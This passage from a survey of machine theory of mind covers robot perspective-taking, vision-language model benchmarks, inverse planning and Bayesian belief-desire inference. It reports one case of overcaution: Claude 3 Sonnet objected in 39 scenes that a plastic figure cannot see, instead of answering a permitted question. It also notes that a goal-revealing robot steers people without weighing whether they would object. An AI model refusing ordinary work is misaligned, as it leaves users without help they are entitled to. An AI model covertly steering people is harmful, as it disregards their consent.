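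Alcedo and colleagues have the machine learn the shift of viewpoint instead, as ToMnet learns what agents can see by watching them. The shift happens in a latent space, meaning a compressed description of the world whose variables the network has chosen for itself. It works like this:

1. A network learns to compress observations into a small set of discrete variables, and learns how an action changes them when nobody else interferes. The robot's beliefs are about the values of these variables.
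2. The robot observes where the other agent is relative to itself, and a planner proposes a sequence of actions for that agent.
3. The robot starts from its own belief and simulates those actions.
4. It adjusts the simulation so that it ends in an estimate of the other agent's belief.

The adjustment uses a Schrödinger bridge, named after the physicist Erwin Schrödinger. He asked how a cloud of particles most probably got from one known distribution to another, given how such particles normally move. The answer changes the normal movement as little as possible while still ending in the right place. If T(x′ | x, a) is the normal probability of going from state x to x′ after action a, the adjusted probability is

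T(x′ | x, a) × ψ(x′) / ψ(x),

where ψ measures how well a state fits with the required ending, and ψ(x) is the average of ψ over the states that normally follow x. Suppose two states are equally likely to come next, with ψ values of 0.9 and 0.3. The average is 0.6, so the adjusted probabilities are 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.6 = 0.75 and 0.5 × 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.25. During training, the network practises on sampled beliefs that another agent could have had, so it knows where each simulation should end. In use it does not know, and estimates the adjustment from the simulated history.

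Alcedo and colleagues tried this in a grid world, where a robot had to follow another agent to an unknown destination, staying close and in view without bumping into it. The robot learned faster and earned more reward with the bridge than with the unadjusted simulation or with no information about the other's belief. It even did better than a robot that received the other agent's true current belief. Alcedo and colleagues attribute this to context, since the true belief came without any history. Because the robot did better with estimated beliefs than with true ones, the extra reward is not evidence that the estimates were accurate.

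The method assumes that the other agent perceives and acts as the robot does, an assumption Alcedo and colleagues plan to change. Such assumptions are a familiar weakness of simulation, and this one would matter more with a person than with another agent in a grid.

### Can vision-language models take a viewpoint?

Reflective markers and motion-capture cameras are not practical in most homes. A vision-language model, which takes in pictures and text and answers in words, might let a robot work out a person's viewpoint from an ordinary camera image. Two recent tests measure this ability separately from recognising what is in the picture. The models tested were much weaker than today's, so the results are more useful for showing what makes the task difficult than for judging current models.

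Góral, Ziarko and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Recognition*, photographed a LEGO figure with a single object in 144 arrangements. They varied where the object was, whether the figure faced it, and the height of the camera. Nine models answered seven questions about each photograph. Three were about recognising the scene, such as how many figures it contained. Two asked for compass directions, with north at the top of the picture. The last two asked whether the figure could see the object (level 1) and where the object was from the figure's perspective (level 2). These are the scores of four of the models, in per cent:

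| Model | Recognising the scene | Direction of the object | Direction the figure faces | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 98.6 | 72.9 | 87.5 | 59.0 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 100 | 95.8 | 64.6 | 59.0 | 39.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96.5 | 89.9 | 55.6 | 56.2 | 35.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 99.8 | 97.2 | 46.5 | 54.2 | 37.5 |

Random guessing would get 50% on the level 1 question and about 32% on the level 2 question, so three of these four models were not far above chance on either.

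The level 1 answer follows from the two compass directions. If the object is to the north and the figure faces north, the figure can see it. Góral and colleagues therefore told the models which way the figure was facing. Scores rose only slightly, which suggests that the models failed to combine the two directions even when they had both. However, the test limited answers to 128 tokens, or roughly a hundred words, which left little room for working this out. Some wrong answers were unrelated to geometry. In 39 of the 144 scenes, the older Claude 3 Sonnet objected that a plastic figure cannot really see.

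Prunty and colleagues included two models that reason at length before answering, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. In their Rotating Figure Task, a model looks down on a person in a room with a symbol on the floor that reads differently from the other side, such as a 6 or a 9. The person may face any direction. On the level 1 question of whether the person can see the symbol, o4-mini scored 99% when the person's orientation was within 45 degrees of the viewer's and 98% when it was nearly opposite, but only 81% to 83% in between. When the question combined left and right with how the symbol looks, o3's score fell from 77% at the smallest angles to 31% at the largest.

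On level 2 questions, the two reasoning models tended to do best when the viewpoints were the same or opposite. Prunty and colleagues suspect the models use a shortcut, swapping left and right when the person is facing them. The shortcut would work for the cup and the screen, where the robot and the person face each other. But if the person stood at (2, −2) and faced up the plan, the cup would be straight ahead of her and the shortcut would put it on her right, whereas the geometric formulas work at any angle.

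Their other test is close to the wrench problem. A director stands behind a grid of shelves and asks for an item such as the smallest star. Some cells have opaque backs, so the director cannot see what is in them, and the model has to ignore any smaller star in those cells. o3 was correct 97% of the time when no hidden item competed with the right one, and 37% of the time when one did. It did much better on requests that depended on the director's left and right, scoring 77%, compared with 85% on requests that did not.

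While searching for the smallest star, o3 seems to have had trouble taking into account that the director could not see the dark cells. The instructions stated this, so the model did not have to work it out from the geometry. Models also showed a similar pattern when the grid was written out in text, so difficulty reading the image does not explain the result.

One remedy would be to have the model estimate where things are and leave the change of viewpoint to the matrix calculation. Currie and colleagues propose training models to estimate positions using computer-generated scenes, in which every position is known exactly. So far they have released a proof-of-concept dataset, which shows a single cube from different heights and covers only distance estimation.

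### Does a social robot need a theory of mind?

*Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics* (Jung, 2026) argues that modelling hidden mental states is the wrong foundation for social robots. Suppose someone walking towards you in a hallway raises a hand and moves it from side to side. On the usual account, you recognise a wave, infer that the person means to greet you, and wave back. Jung thinks this account makes three doubtful assumptions: that behaviour gets its meaning from the mental states behind it, that understanding people means inferring those states, and that someone who only watches, without taking part, has all the information needed.

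Jung's alternative comes largely from ethnomethodology, which studies how people make their actions understandable to one another. On this view, a raised hand is only a potential greeting until someone responds to it as one. A robot should therefore treat each of its actions partly as a hypothesis about what is going on, see how the person responds, and repair any misunderstanding. Engineers would put less effort into modelling minds and more into training robots to keep an interaction going.

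Jung credits theory of mind with major advances and does not want to discard it, but claims that it fits only some social situations and that robots relying on it will therefore plateau. Jung offers no experiment comparing the two approaches, but points to systems that seem to work without inferring mental states. Large language models, for example, produce sensible replies by predicting what would plausibly come next.

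Defenders of theory of mind can answer that what plausibly comes next often depends on what the other person knows. On the director's request for the smallest star, o3 did badly exactly when the right response depended on what the director could not see. Another of Jung's examples, a 2016 planner for self-driving cars by Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues, takes into account how other drivers will react. But it predicts their reactions using a model of what drivers want. It assumes that they maximise a reward function, which the researchers estimated from human driving.

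A more basic reply is that interaction is not always possible or safe. The resident is in the next room when the robot picks up her glasses, so it cannot watch how she responds until she is already searching for them. A host should not find out about a guest's nut allergy by serving the walnut cake. In such cases the robot or the host has to predict the effect of the act beforehand, using some model of the other person.

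Jung's point is stronger for what people want than for what they can see. A robot cannot calculate from sight lines which of two visible balls someone would like. HRP-2 used geometry to rule out the balls she could not see, then asked her rather than guessing.

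## Inferring goals from actions

An observer that cannot ask, as HRP-2 did, may still be able to tell what someone wants from what she is doing. Inverse planning, which assumes that the actor behaves fairly sensibly, does this in four steps:

1. List the goals the actor might have, and give each one a prior, meaning its probability before the actor has done anything.
2. For each goal, compute the action value of everything the actor could do next if that were its goal.
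3. Turn these values into the probability that the actor will take each action.
4. When the actor acts, use Bayes' rule to raise the probability of the goals that made this action likely and lower the probability of the others.

For the third step, most researchers use the Boltzmann rule, which gets its name from statistical physics. If the actor's goal is g, the probability that it takes action a in state s is

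P(a | s, g) = exp(β × Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β × Q(s, a′)),

where Q is the action value under goal g and the sum covers all the available actions. The number β says how reliably the actor picks the best action. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and when β is very high it almost always does the best thing. The rule has to leave room for bad choices, because an observer that expected none would rule out the right goal for good after a single misstep.

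The fourth step is then

P(g | a) ∝ P(a | s, g) × P(g).

### Two steps along a corridor

An actor stands in a corridor midway between A and B, three steps from each. It can step left or right, and each step costs 1. If its goal is B, a step towards B leaves two more to go, so the action value is −3. A step towards A leaves four more, so the value is −5. With β = 1, the probability that it steps towards B is

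exp(−3) / (exp(−3) + exp(−5)) = 0.88,

and the probability that it steps towards A is 0.12. If its goal is A, these two figures swap places.

The observer starts with a probability of 0.50 for each goal. Each of the actor's two steps towards B is 7.4 times as likely under goal B as under goal A. The first step raises the probability of B to 0.88, and the second raises it to 0.98.

With β = 0.5, each step is only 2.7 times as likely under B as under A. The probability of B is then 0.73 after one step and 0.88 after two. The conclusion depends on how rational the observer assumes the actor is, and these two steps cannot establish how rational it is. The observer would have to estimate β from other evidence, such as how the actor pursues goals the observer already knows. Since β multiplies the action values, doubling it has the same effect as doubling the penalty for every step, so the observer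 cannot tell the two apart.

### Guessing where an alien is going

Baker and colleagues tested whether people infer goals in this way. In the first of three experiments, 16 people watched animations of a small circle moving through a maze towards one of three places, A, B or C. The researchers told them the circle was an intelligent alien. Each animation stopped partway, and the participants rated how likely each place was to be the circle's goal.

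A wall stood in the alien's way, and in some mazes it had a gap. When the wall was solid, the shortest routes to A and B both went around it, so participants could not yet tell which one the alien was heading for. When there was a gap, an alien heading for B would have gone through it. Participants who saw the alien go around the wall instead thought A was nearly twice as likely as B to be the goal.

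In the second experiment, participants saw a longer path and judged what the alien had been heading for at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw several journeys by the same alien and judged which of two routes it would take from a new starting point. Baker and colleagues compared these judgements with three inverse-planning models, which allowed different kinds of goals, and with a rule of thumb that considers only the alien's latest move. These are the correlations with people's judgements, where 1 would be a perfect match:

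| What the model assumes about the goal | Goal partway through | Goal at an earlier point | Route from a new start |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is one fixed place | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| It can change along the way | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| It can include a subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| It is whatever the alien last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The rule of thumb did almost as well as the best model in the first experiment, because most of the paths pointed fairly clearly to one place. It failed when the latest move fitted both A and B and only the earlier detour distinguished them.

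In the third experiment, some aliens repeatedly detoured through the same empty square. Participants expected such an alien to go there again, especially if the detour was long. Only the subgoal model predicted this well. The model with changing goals explained each detour as a change of goal, so it predicted more arbitrary changes later. Since no model was best in every experiment, Baker and colleagues suggest that people work out what kind of goal an actor has as well as which goal it is.

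The correlations are impressive, but they measure how well the models agreed with human judges, not whether the judges were right about anyone's goals. The experimenters drew the paths themselves and told participants to expect an intelligent alien with a goal. The models also assumed that the alien could see the whole maze, so they could not represent false beliefs.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

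Baker and colleagues also call their approach a kind of inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described in 2000. This method reverses ordinary reinforcement learning by starting with someone's behaviour and looking for a reward function that would make that behaviour close to optimal.

A goal is a very simple reward function, in which the actor loses reward with every step until it arrives. Other reward functions can express that someone likes apples a little more than pears, or would rather walk further than climb stairs. They can therefore describe what a person wants better, but they also give the observer many more explanations to choose between. A reward function that gives every outcome zero is useless as an explanation, because it makes all behaviour equally good and so fits anything the actor does.

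In 2007, Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir published a Bayesian version that gives each possible reward function a probability. If the only candidates are "reach A" and "reach B", and the actor follows the Boltzmann rule, the calculation is the same as in the corridor example.

The calculation takes a lot of computation in larger settings, because the observer has to solve the actor's planning problem for every candidate reward function, often for every state the actor could be in, before it can interpret a single step. People understand each other without doing anything like this, and they do not plan perfectly.

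### Actors who plan badly

The Boltzmann rule treats each mistake as a separate slip. But a person who leaves home without her keys may act sensibly from then on and still end up locked out. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) built a model observer that allows for this sort of failure.

It assumes that the actor plans a limited distance ahead, carries out that partial plan, and then plans again. The distance varies at random, though very long and very short plans are unlikely. The observer keeps a set of guesses, each combining a goal with a partial plan. It gives more weight to guesses that fit what the actor does, and extends a plan only when the actor reaches the end of it or does something unexpected. This saves a great deal of computation, because the observer never has to work out a complete plan for every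 goal.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared it with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning on four tasks. The table shows how often each method's top guess was right three-quarters of the way through the actor's path, and how long each took per step on average:

| Task | Possible goals | Limited-planner method | Inverse reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a taxi passenger to a destination | 3 | 67%, 2.6 s | 92%, 0.2 s |
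| Fetching a gem from behind locked doors | 3 | 74%, 0.9 s | 33%, 154 s |
| Spelling a word with lettered blocks | 5 | 91%, 4.2 s | 56%, 64 s |
| Attacking computer servers | 20 | 87%, 28 s | 5%, 1,069 s |

In the gem and server tasks, inverse reinforcement learning did no better than chance, mainly because the problems were too large for it to finish computing the action values. When the researchers let it concentrate on the states the actor was going to visit, which no real observer could know, its scores on the last three tasks rose to 80%, 96% and 100%. So the limited-planner method was more accurate largely because its computation was more efficient. Many of the test paths also came from the same model of planning that the method assumes, although it still scored 79% on gem paths and 73% on block paths produced by five people.

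The comparison with human judgement is better evidence for the limited planner itself. Eight people watched ten paths in the gem task and guessed the actor's goal. Their guesses had a correlation of 0.89 with the limited-planner method but only 0.51 with inverse reinforcement learning, even though the latter was given the path in advance.

On one path, the actor picked up a key, set off, and then went back for another key that it needed only for the blue gem. People and the limited-planner method switched their guess to blue, but inverse reinforcement learning still gave yellow a high probability. Under the Boltzmann rule, the actor could easily have gone back to correct a random slip. Similarly, in the corridor, a step towards B followed by a step back returns the observer's probability to its starting value of 0.50.

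In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) added two more kinds of mistake. An actor may briefly confuse its goal with a similar one, or may mean to do one thing and do another. In one of their displays, the actor uses its key on the first of two doors in front of a red gem, without collecting the keys it will need later, and gets stuck at the second door. As soon as the actor opened the first door, people recognised that it wanted the red gem, although they could see it would never get there. The model that allowed for these mistakes made the same inference. The Boltzmann model's inference shifted towards the yellow gem, because that was now the only one the actor could reach.

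In another display, the actor stacks blocks to spell "paer". People guessed that the word was meant to be "pear", whereas the Boltzmann model rated "reap" as more likely because it takes fewer moves to reach from "paer". Across all displays, people's guesses correlated with those of the model that includes mistakes at 0.87 for gems and 0.86 for blocks. Simpler models did slightly better on a few kinds of error. The Boltzmann model, for example, did well on planning mistakes that the actor corrected after a move or two.

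This matters for a machine meant to help, because people often need help most when their plans have failed. A robot that sees the resident locked outside should not conclude that she wanted to be in the garden. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues likewise argue that machines learning human values should not treat people's failures as evidence that those people never wanted to succeed.

An observer can also be too ready to see mistakes. If the resident keeps skipping her exercises, she may be bad at planning her day, or she may not want to exercise. A model that allows for enough mistakes can explain her behavior either way, so the inference depends mostly on the prior. These experiments had a right answer because the researchers had given the actor its goal. With a real person, the robot has to look for further evidence, such as whether she tries the door again or sits down with a book.

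### Goals that are not on the list

Suppose the actor in the corridor is heading for a window beyond B. An observer that has listed only A and B will still be 98% sure of B after two steps, because Bayes' rule divides probability only among the goals on the list. The same error can occur when the actor is a person, because nobody can list every goal a person might have.

Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, let the observer come up with possible goals while watching the actor. They used the lettered blocks again, but the actor could now be spelling any English word of three to eight letters, so each display allowed between 145 and 807 words. When the actor puts "i" on top of "nk", the observer uses a simple model of English spelling to propose "pink". It then uses inverse planning to check that guess against what the actor does next. If the actor puts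 "t" on top of the "p", "pink" becomes unlikely, since anyone spelling it would have kept the "p" free.

A hundred people played the same game. On a scale where 1 means identical guesses, the overlap between their guesses and the model's was 0.33 to 0.36, compared with 0.31 for exact inference over every possible word and 0.30 to 0.32 for the spelling model alone. The differences are small, but the model was about as accurate as exact inference and used a fraction of the computation. It matched people best when it kept only two guesses at a time. Like people, it held on to an early wrong guess after misleading moves.

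Outside word games, a language model can propose the possible goals. In an example from *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), someone is booking a restaurant for Alice's surprise party and does not know what she likes to eat. The language model proposes 20 hypotheses about her tastes, and the system updates their probabilities by explicit inverse planning as it reads about her actions. The system gave the highest probability to her true preferences, while a language model without inverse planning gave a 62% probability to her liking plain or comfort food. This is only one example, but it is close to the problem of the host and the cherry pie, with the added difficulty that asking the guest would spoil the surprise.

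*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) applies the idea to teaching a robot arm by demonstration. A person might put a spatula and then a brush into a pot. The robot has to infer that the task is to put utensils in the pot upright in order of size, so that it can do the same with other utensils in another kitchen. A vision-language model writes candidate explanations as short computer programs. A planner scores each one by how sensible the demonstration would have been if the explanation were right, and by how specifically the explanation fits the demonstration. The language model uses the scores to propose better candidates.

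The method raised the success rate on new scenes by 34 percentage points after one demonstration and 28 points after three, compared with systems that used a vision-language model and a planner without this scoring. So far the arm can only pick things up, move them and put them down. The list of goals is now open-ended, but it contains only what the language model generates, so it may leave out an unusual wish.

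### Asking, looking and steering

So far the observer has only watched, but it can learn more by acting, most obviously by talking. The system in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) gets its candidate goals from conversation. After each exchange, a language model adds, refines or removes goals, and one version also estimates how probable each set of goals is.

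*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson et al., 2025) describes how a robot can infer a person's goal from what she says and does, and decide when a question is worth interrupting her for. For example, someone asks for a sweet, healthy breakfast and fetches oats and fruit. She could be making porridge or a parfait, so the robot might ask whether she wants something warm or chilled.

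The robot measures its uncertainty by entropy, H = −Σ p(g) log p(g), which is highest when all n goals on its current list are equally likely. It asks a question when

H > C × log n,

where C is the cost of interrupting. This cost is high just after a question and falls as time passes. With two equally likely dishes, H / log n is 1, and with a 90:10 split it is about 0.47. If C has fallen to 0.6, the robot asks in the first case and keeps quiet in the second. It chooses the question whose answer should reduce the entropy most.

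In 967 simulated cooking sessions, the robot's top guess was right 57.5% of the time without questions, compared with 56.7% for a method that used dialogue alone. But it caused only 4.9 unnecessary steps per meal, while the dialogue method caused 13.4. The robot chose actions that would be useful for several of the likely dishes, so it could help before it knew exactly what the person was making. With about two questions per meal, its top guess was right 75% to 79% of the time, and the unnecessary steps fell to between 3.1 and 4.1. The simulated cooks never made mistakes or changed their minds, and the researchers ran only three trials with real people.

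The rule for when to ask depends on how unsure the robot is, but not on how much harm a wrong guess would do. A robot that was 90% sure a guest could eat walnuts wouldn't ask her, just as it wouldn't ask if it were 90% sure she wanted a blue napkin.

An observer can also move to where it will learn more. *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (Zhang, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an observer that can place one monitor on a map with two possible goals. A spot on the way to only one goal is better than a spot on the way to both, even though the actor is almost certain to pass the shared spot. The monitor is then informative even if it never goes off. For instance, if an actor heading for the first goal would pass it 90% of the time, and an actor heading for the second 10% of the time, silence lowers the probability of the first goal from 50% to 10%.

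Zhang and colleagues tested several observers that tried to infer an actor's goal while seeing only a small part of a grid. In the easiest setting, an observer that moved at random and learned only when it saw the actor identified the right goal out of three in 24% of cases. An observer that searched for the actor and followed it was right in 66% of cases. Two observers that also learned from not seeing the actor, and moved according to their beliefs, were each right in 82%. In the hardest setting, a simple strategy of moving towards the actor's most likely position succeeded 60% of the time, while a more elaborate planner fell to 30% because it could not look far enough ahead.

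A robot can also influence what a person does so that her actions reveal her goal. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026), the robot looks for "critical decision points", where people with different goals would do different things next. Suppose the ingredients on the counter could be used for either a salad or a stew. The robot fetches the remaining ingredients that both dishes need and leaves the person to put the kale in either the bowl or the pan. Her choice shows which dish she is making.

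In simulations with 30 recipes, which took 18.7 steps on average, this method added 0.7 unnecessary steps. A robot that tried to gain as much information as possible at each point added 7.0, often by committing to the wrong dish. One that updated its beliefs without steering the person added 11.0. A version that looked for decision points but ignored what had already happened added 9.5, partly because it fetched combinations that no recipe uses.

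This method needs a complete list of recipes and many examples of how people make each one, so it can't handle open-ended goals as the team's 2025 system could. It also assumes that the person sticks to one goal. In the two kitchen trials with a real robot, one of the researchers played the cook.

Ghose and colleagues used the same technique in a game of hide-and-seek, where the robot steers the hider into revealing her strategy, then uses what it learns against her to catch her sooner. People often don't notice this kind of steering. They are unlikely to mind it when the robot only fetches a spoon first, but the formula that selects the robot's actions includes terms for progress on the task and information about the person's goal, and none for whether the person would object.

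## Inferring beliefs together with desires

The aliens in the maze experiments could see every wall, so an observer only had to work out where they wanted to go. People usually see much less, and act on what they expect to find. Suppose the resident leaves her glasses on the table, and the robot puts them in a drawer while she is away. When she comes back and walks to the table, a robot that assumes she knows where everything is will conclude that she wants something else on the table. To understand her, it has to infer her beliefs and desires together.

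The standard example comes from the 2017 study by Baker and colleagues. A campus has two parking spots for food trucks, and three trucks that might come: Korean, Lebanese and Mexican. A hungry student leaves his office and sees the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building blocks his view of the far one. He walks past the Korean truck and round the building, sees the Lebanese truck in the far spot, and goes back to the Korean truck.

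People who watch this judge that the student likes Mexican food best and Lebanese food least, and that he expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building. The Mexican truck is not on campus that day, so an observer that looked for his goal only among the things in the scene would never find it. But his goal is simple to infer from his path. He passed the Korean truck, so he was hoping for something better and thought he had a fair chance of getting it. He then walked away from the Lebanese truck, so he wasn't hoping for Lebanese food.

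### Perception, belief and planning in one formula

Baker and colleagues model the student as a POMDP, an agent that plans from its beliefs because it cannot see everything. Let S be the situation (where he is and where the trucks are), O what he sees, B₀ his belief beforehand, B₁ his belief afterwards, D his desires and A his next action. Then

P(B₀, B₁, D, O, S | A) ∝ P(A | B₁, D) × P(B₁ | O, B₀) × P(O | S) × P(B₀, D, S).

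The last factor is the prior. P(O | S) covers perception. The student sees anything with a clear line to where he stands, in any direction, so this factor follows from the geometry of visual perspective-taking. P(B₁ | O, B₀) is the belief update. Once he sees the Lebanese truck in the far spot, he stops believing that the Mexican truck is there. P(A | B₁, D) is planning, which uses the Boltzmann rule as before, except that the action values now depend on his beliefs instead of the truth. A false belief can therefore explain an action that would otherwise look foolish. For a longer walk, the observer repeats the calculation at every step.

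The more the student wants Mexican food, the less sure he has to be of finding it for looking to be worthwhile. Suppose a Korean meal is worth 10 to him, a Lebanese meal is worth nothing, and each step he walks subtracts 1. The Korean truck is two steps from the office, so going straight there gives him 10 − 2 = 8. To see the far spot, he has to walk six steps from the office to the corner of the building. From there, the far truck is two steps ahead and the Korean truck is four steps back. If a Mexican meal is worth 20 to him, going to look gives him 20 − 8 = 12 if the Mexican truck is there and 10 − 10 = 0 if he has to go back to the Korean truck. Looking is then the better choice only if he is more than 67% sure of finding the Mexican truck. If a Mexican meal is worth 30 to him, being 37% sure is enough.

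The same action can result from a confident belief or a strong desire. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) describes a student, Harold, who walks to the campus library on a Sunday and finds it shut. He probably thought it would be open, but he may have been nearly sure it was shut and needed a book so badly that he went anyway.

Now let the observer consider six equally likely combinations. The student's favourite truck is Mexican, Lebanese or Korean, and he is 90% sure that either the Mexican or the Lebanese truck is in the far spot. Korean food is worth 10 to him in every case, a Mexican or Lebanese favourite is worth 20, and anything else is worth nothing. With β = 0.5, the probabilities change like this:

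| Favourite | Expects in the far spot | At the start | After he passes the Korean truck | After he turns back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican | Mexican | 17% | 47% | 92% |
| Mexican | Lebanese | 17% | 2% | 4% |
| Lebanese | Lebanese | 17% | 47% | 0.2% |
| Lebanese | Mexican | 17% | 2% | Under 0.1% |
| Korean | Either | 33% | 2% | 4% |

When the student passes the Korean truck, the observer can infer that he probably expects to find his favourite truck further on, but not which truck that is. When he turns back, the observer can infer both which truck he prefers and what he had expected to find. By then he has seen the far spot, so turning back is direct evidence only about his tastes. The observer can infer his earlier belief from it only because it has kept track of which beliefs go with which tastes, which an observer that tracked beliefs and desires separately could not do.

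### How well the model matches people

In Baker and colleagues' first experiment, 16 people watched animations like this one and rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had expected to find in the far spot. The analysis covers 73 scenarios.

In the second experiment, 176 people saw the path of someone looking for lunch, but not the three food carts he was choosing between. They knew that he liked cart A best and cart C least, and that A or B might be closed. They judged from his route where each cart stood, so they had to work out what he must have seen.

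Baker and colleagues compared people's judgements with the full model and three simpler ones. One assumes that the actor knows where everything is, and another that walking costs him nothing. The third ignores mental states and uses cues from his movement, such as whether he is heading towards a truck. These are the correlations:

| Model | Desires | Earlier beliefs | Where the carts were |
|---|---|---|---|
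| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Actor knows everything | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking is free | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

A model that assumes the actor knows everything cannot explain a detour to look behind a building, because such an actor would have no reason to look. If walking took no effort, a long detour would not be evidence that the actor strongly hoped to find something there.

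The movement cues predicted people's belief ratings as well as the full model did. Baker and colleagues reply that those predictions fell into two clumps with little variation within each, and that they had to fit the cues separately to each experiment, using 10 adjustable weights for the first and 48 for the second. That is a fair reply, but it means the belief ratings alone are not good evidence that people reason by inverse planning. The better evidence is that one model did well on all three kinds of judgement.

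The figure of 0.91 for desires also makes the model look more precise than it is. The scenarios fall into seven types, such as going straight to the near truck, or checking the far spot and coming back. The model predicted the differences between types well, but within a type its predictions barely correlated with people's desire ratings (a partial correlation of 0.07). The partial correlation for beliefs was 0.28.

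The 2011 paper was the first to infer beliefs and desires jointly by inverting a POMDP. Its correlations were similar, 0.90 for desires and 0.76 for beliefs, but its scenarios and participants appear to be the same as those in the first 2017 experiment, so it is not independent support. It also tests another simplified model, in which the actor never updates his beliefs, and the correlations fell to 0.61 for desires and 0.39 for beliefs. The paper suggests that beliefs are harder to infer because actions show them less directly than desires. Someone who wants a drink reaches for the glass, but no movement shows as directly what she thinks is in it.

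As in the maze experiments, these numbers measure only agreement with human judges. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that people may expect others to be rational when they are not, and a machine that copied human judgement perfectly would make the same error.

The household robot could use the reasoning from the cart experiment to correct its record of what a person has noticed. If the resident walks straight past the table to the drawer, she probably heard the drawer close.

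People also use this kind of inference to decide whether someone is worth watching. In *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) had people play a treasure hunt in which they needed an amulet carried by one of several wizards. Another player knew which wizard had it. Watching that player carried a smaller penalty per step than exploring, but helped only if that player needed the same amulet. A model inferred the other player's goals and beliefs, and kept watching only while this was likely to be worthwhile. Its predictions of how long people would watch had a correlation of 0.83 with how long they did. On one map, adding two wizards raised people's average watching time from 2.9 steps to 7.0, and the model predicted nearly the same increase.

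### The cost of listing every mind

The calculation is large even in the tiny food-truck world. The 2011 model allowed seven levels of reward for each of the three trucks, which makes 7³ = 343 possible sets of tastes, and it had to solve the student's planning problem for each one. With ten trucks, there would be about 282 million sets.

The number of possible beliefs also grows quickly. Three carts can stand in six arrangements, and two of them can each be open or closed, so there are 24 possible worlds. Ten carts in ten places have more than 3.6 million arrangements, and a belief assigns a probability to every one. Since any belief can go with any set of tastes, the observer has to multiply the number of possible beliefs by the number of possible sets of tastes.

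Baker and colleagues suggest that the observer could save computation by estimating the actor's desires from a rough guess about beliefs, then using those desires to improve the guess. But a person still has to build the model. Someone decided that it should include trucks, walls and parking spots but not the weather, and the finished model can't be used to infer that a dinner guest hates cherry pie.

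### Language models inside the planner

A language model already knows a good deal about guests and pies, so researchers have started using one to build the model of each situation. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, automate the whole process:

1. A language model reads a story and lists what happens and what the person does and says.
2. It proposes the smallest set of mental variables that might answer the question, such as a belief and an observation.
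3. It suggests a few possible values for each variable, and the system drops the unlikely ones.
4. It estimates the probabilities that Bayes' rule needs, such as how likely an action is given a belief and a goal.
5. If the answer is still too uncertain, the system adds another variable or goes back a step in the story, and repeats the calculation.

To decide whether to stop, AutoToM gives each model M a utility,

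U = −H − α|M|,

where H is the entropy of the answer, |M| is the number of mental variables and α is a small cost for each. In one story, a florist called Kavya sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey damages them without her knowing, and she starts to arrange them in a bouquet. Does she think they are fresh? The first model leaves out what she does next and gives a probability of 50%. The entropy is then 0.693 and the variables cost 0.04, so the utility is −0.733, just below the threshold of −0.693. AutoToM therefore adds her goal and her action. A florist who wants a beautiful bouquet would not use roses she thought were damaged.

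With GPT-4o as its language model, AutoToM averaged 80.9% on five benchmarks, compared with 63.4% for GPT-4o asked directly. When the researchers specified the variables by hand, the average was 82.7%, so automating that step reduced accuracy only slightly. The system still sometimes proposes irrelevant hypotheses, misjudges probabilities when several hypotheses are similar, or leaves out a variable that matters. Leaving out a variable is the most worrying error for a robot meant to be considerate, because the system can assign high confidence to an answer that ignores something the person cares about.

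Long sequences of actions are another problem. The MMToM-QA benchmark has 600 questions about people looking for things in a simulated apartment, and an average video shows about 36 actions. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) breaks such a sequence into separate Bayesian updates. At each step, a language model estimates how likely the action would be under each combination of goal and belief.

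A large model has the general knowledge for this but not the habits of the simulated apartment, and it is expensive to retrain. So the researchers train a small model and use the change in its predictions to correct the large one:

P(a) ∝ P_large(a) × P_trained(a) / P_untrained(a).

Suppose a man is looking for wine, and the large model assigns equal probability to his opening a basket and his walking to a cabinet. Training raises the small model's probability for the cabinet from 0.3 to 0.6 and lowers the basket's from 0.7 to 0.4. The corrected probability of the cabinet is then 0.78.

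This planner scored 81.3% on MMToM-QA with a 405-billion-parameter model, compared with 69.4% without the correction and 76.7% for the best earlier system. It scored about 80% when the researchers moved the stories to settings such as a medieval castle and outer space, although the small model had trained only on apartments.

A robot can use the same idea while working with someone. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026), a person and a robot arm built a block structure together. Each had a picture of how the structure should look from their own side, and neither could see the other's. For each picture the person might have, a language model predicted what she would do next. The model then compared these predictions with what she did, and the robot updated the probability of each picture. Ordinary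 code checked that every move the robot planned was physically possible.

In a pilot with five people, pairs took an average of 5.2 steps with this inference and 6.4 without it. With a robot trained by reinforcement learning, the average was 10.2, but four of the five people gave up in frustration. Five people are too few to establish the difference between 5.2 and 6.4. The robot inferred only goals. Both partners could see all the blocks, so neither had a false belief about them.

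### A programming language for other minds

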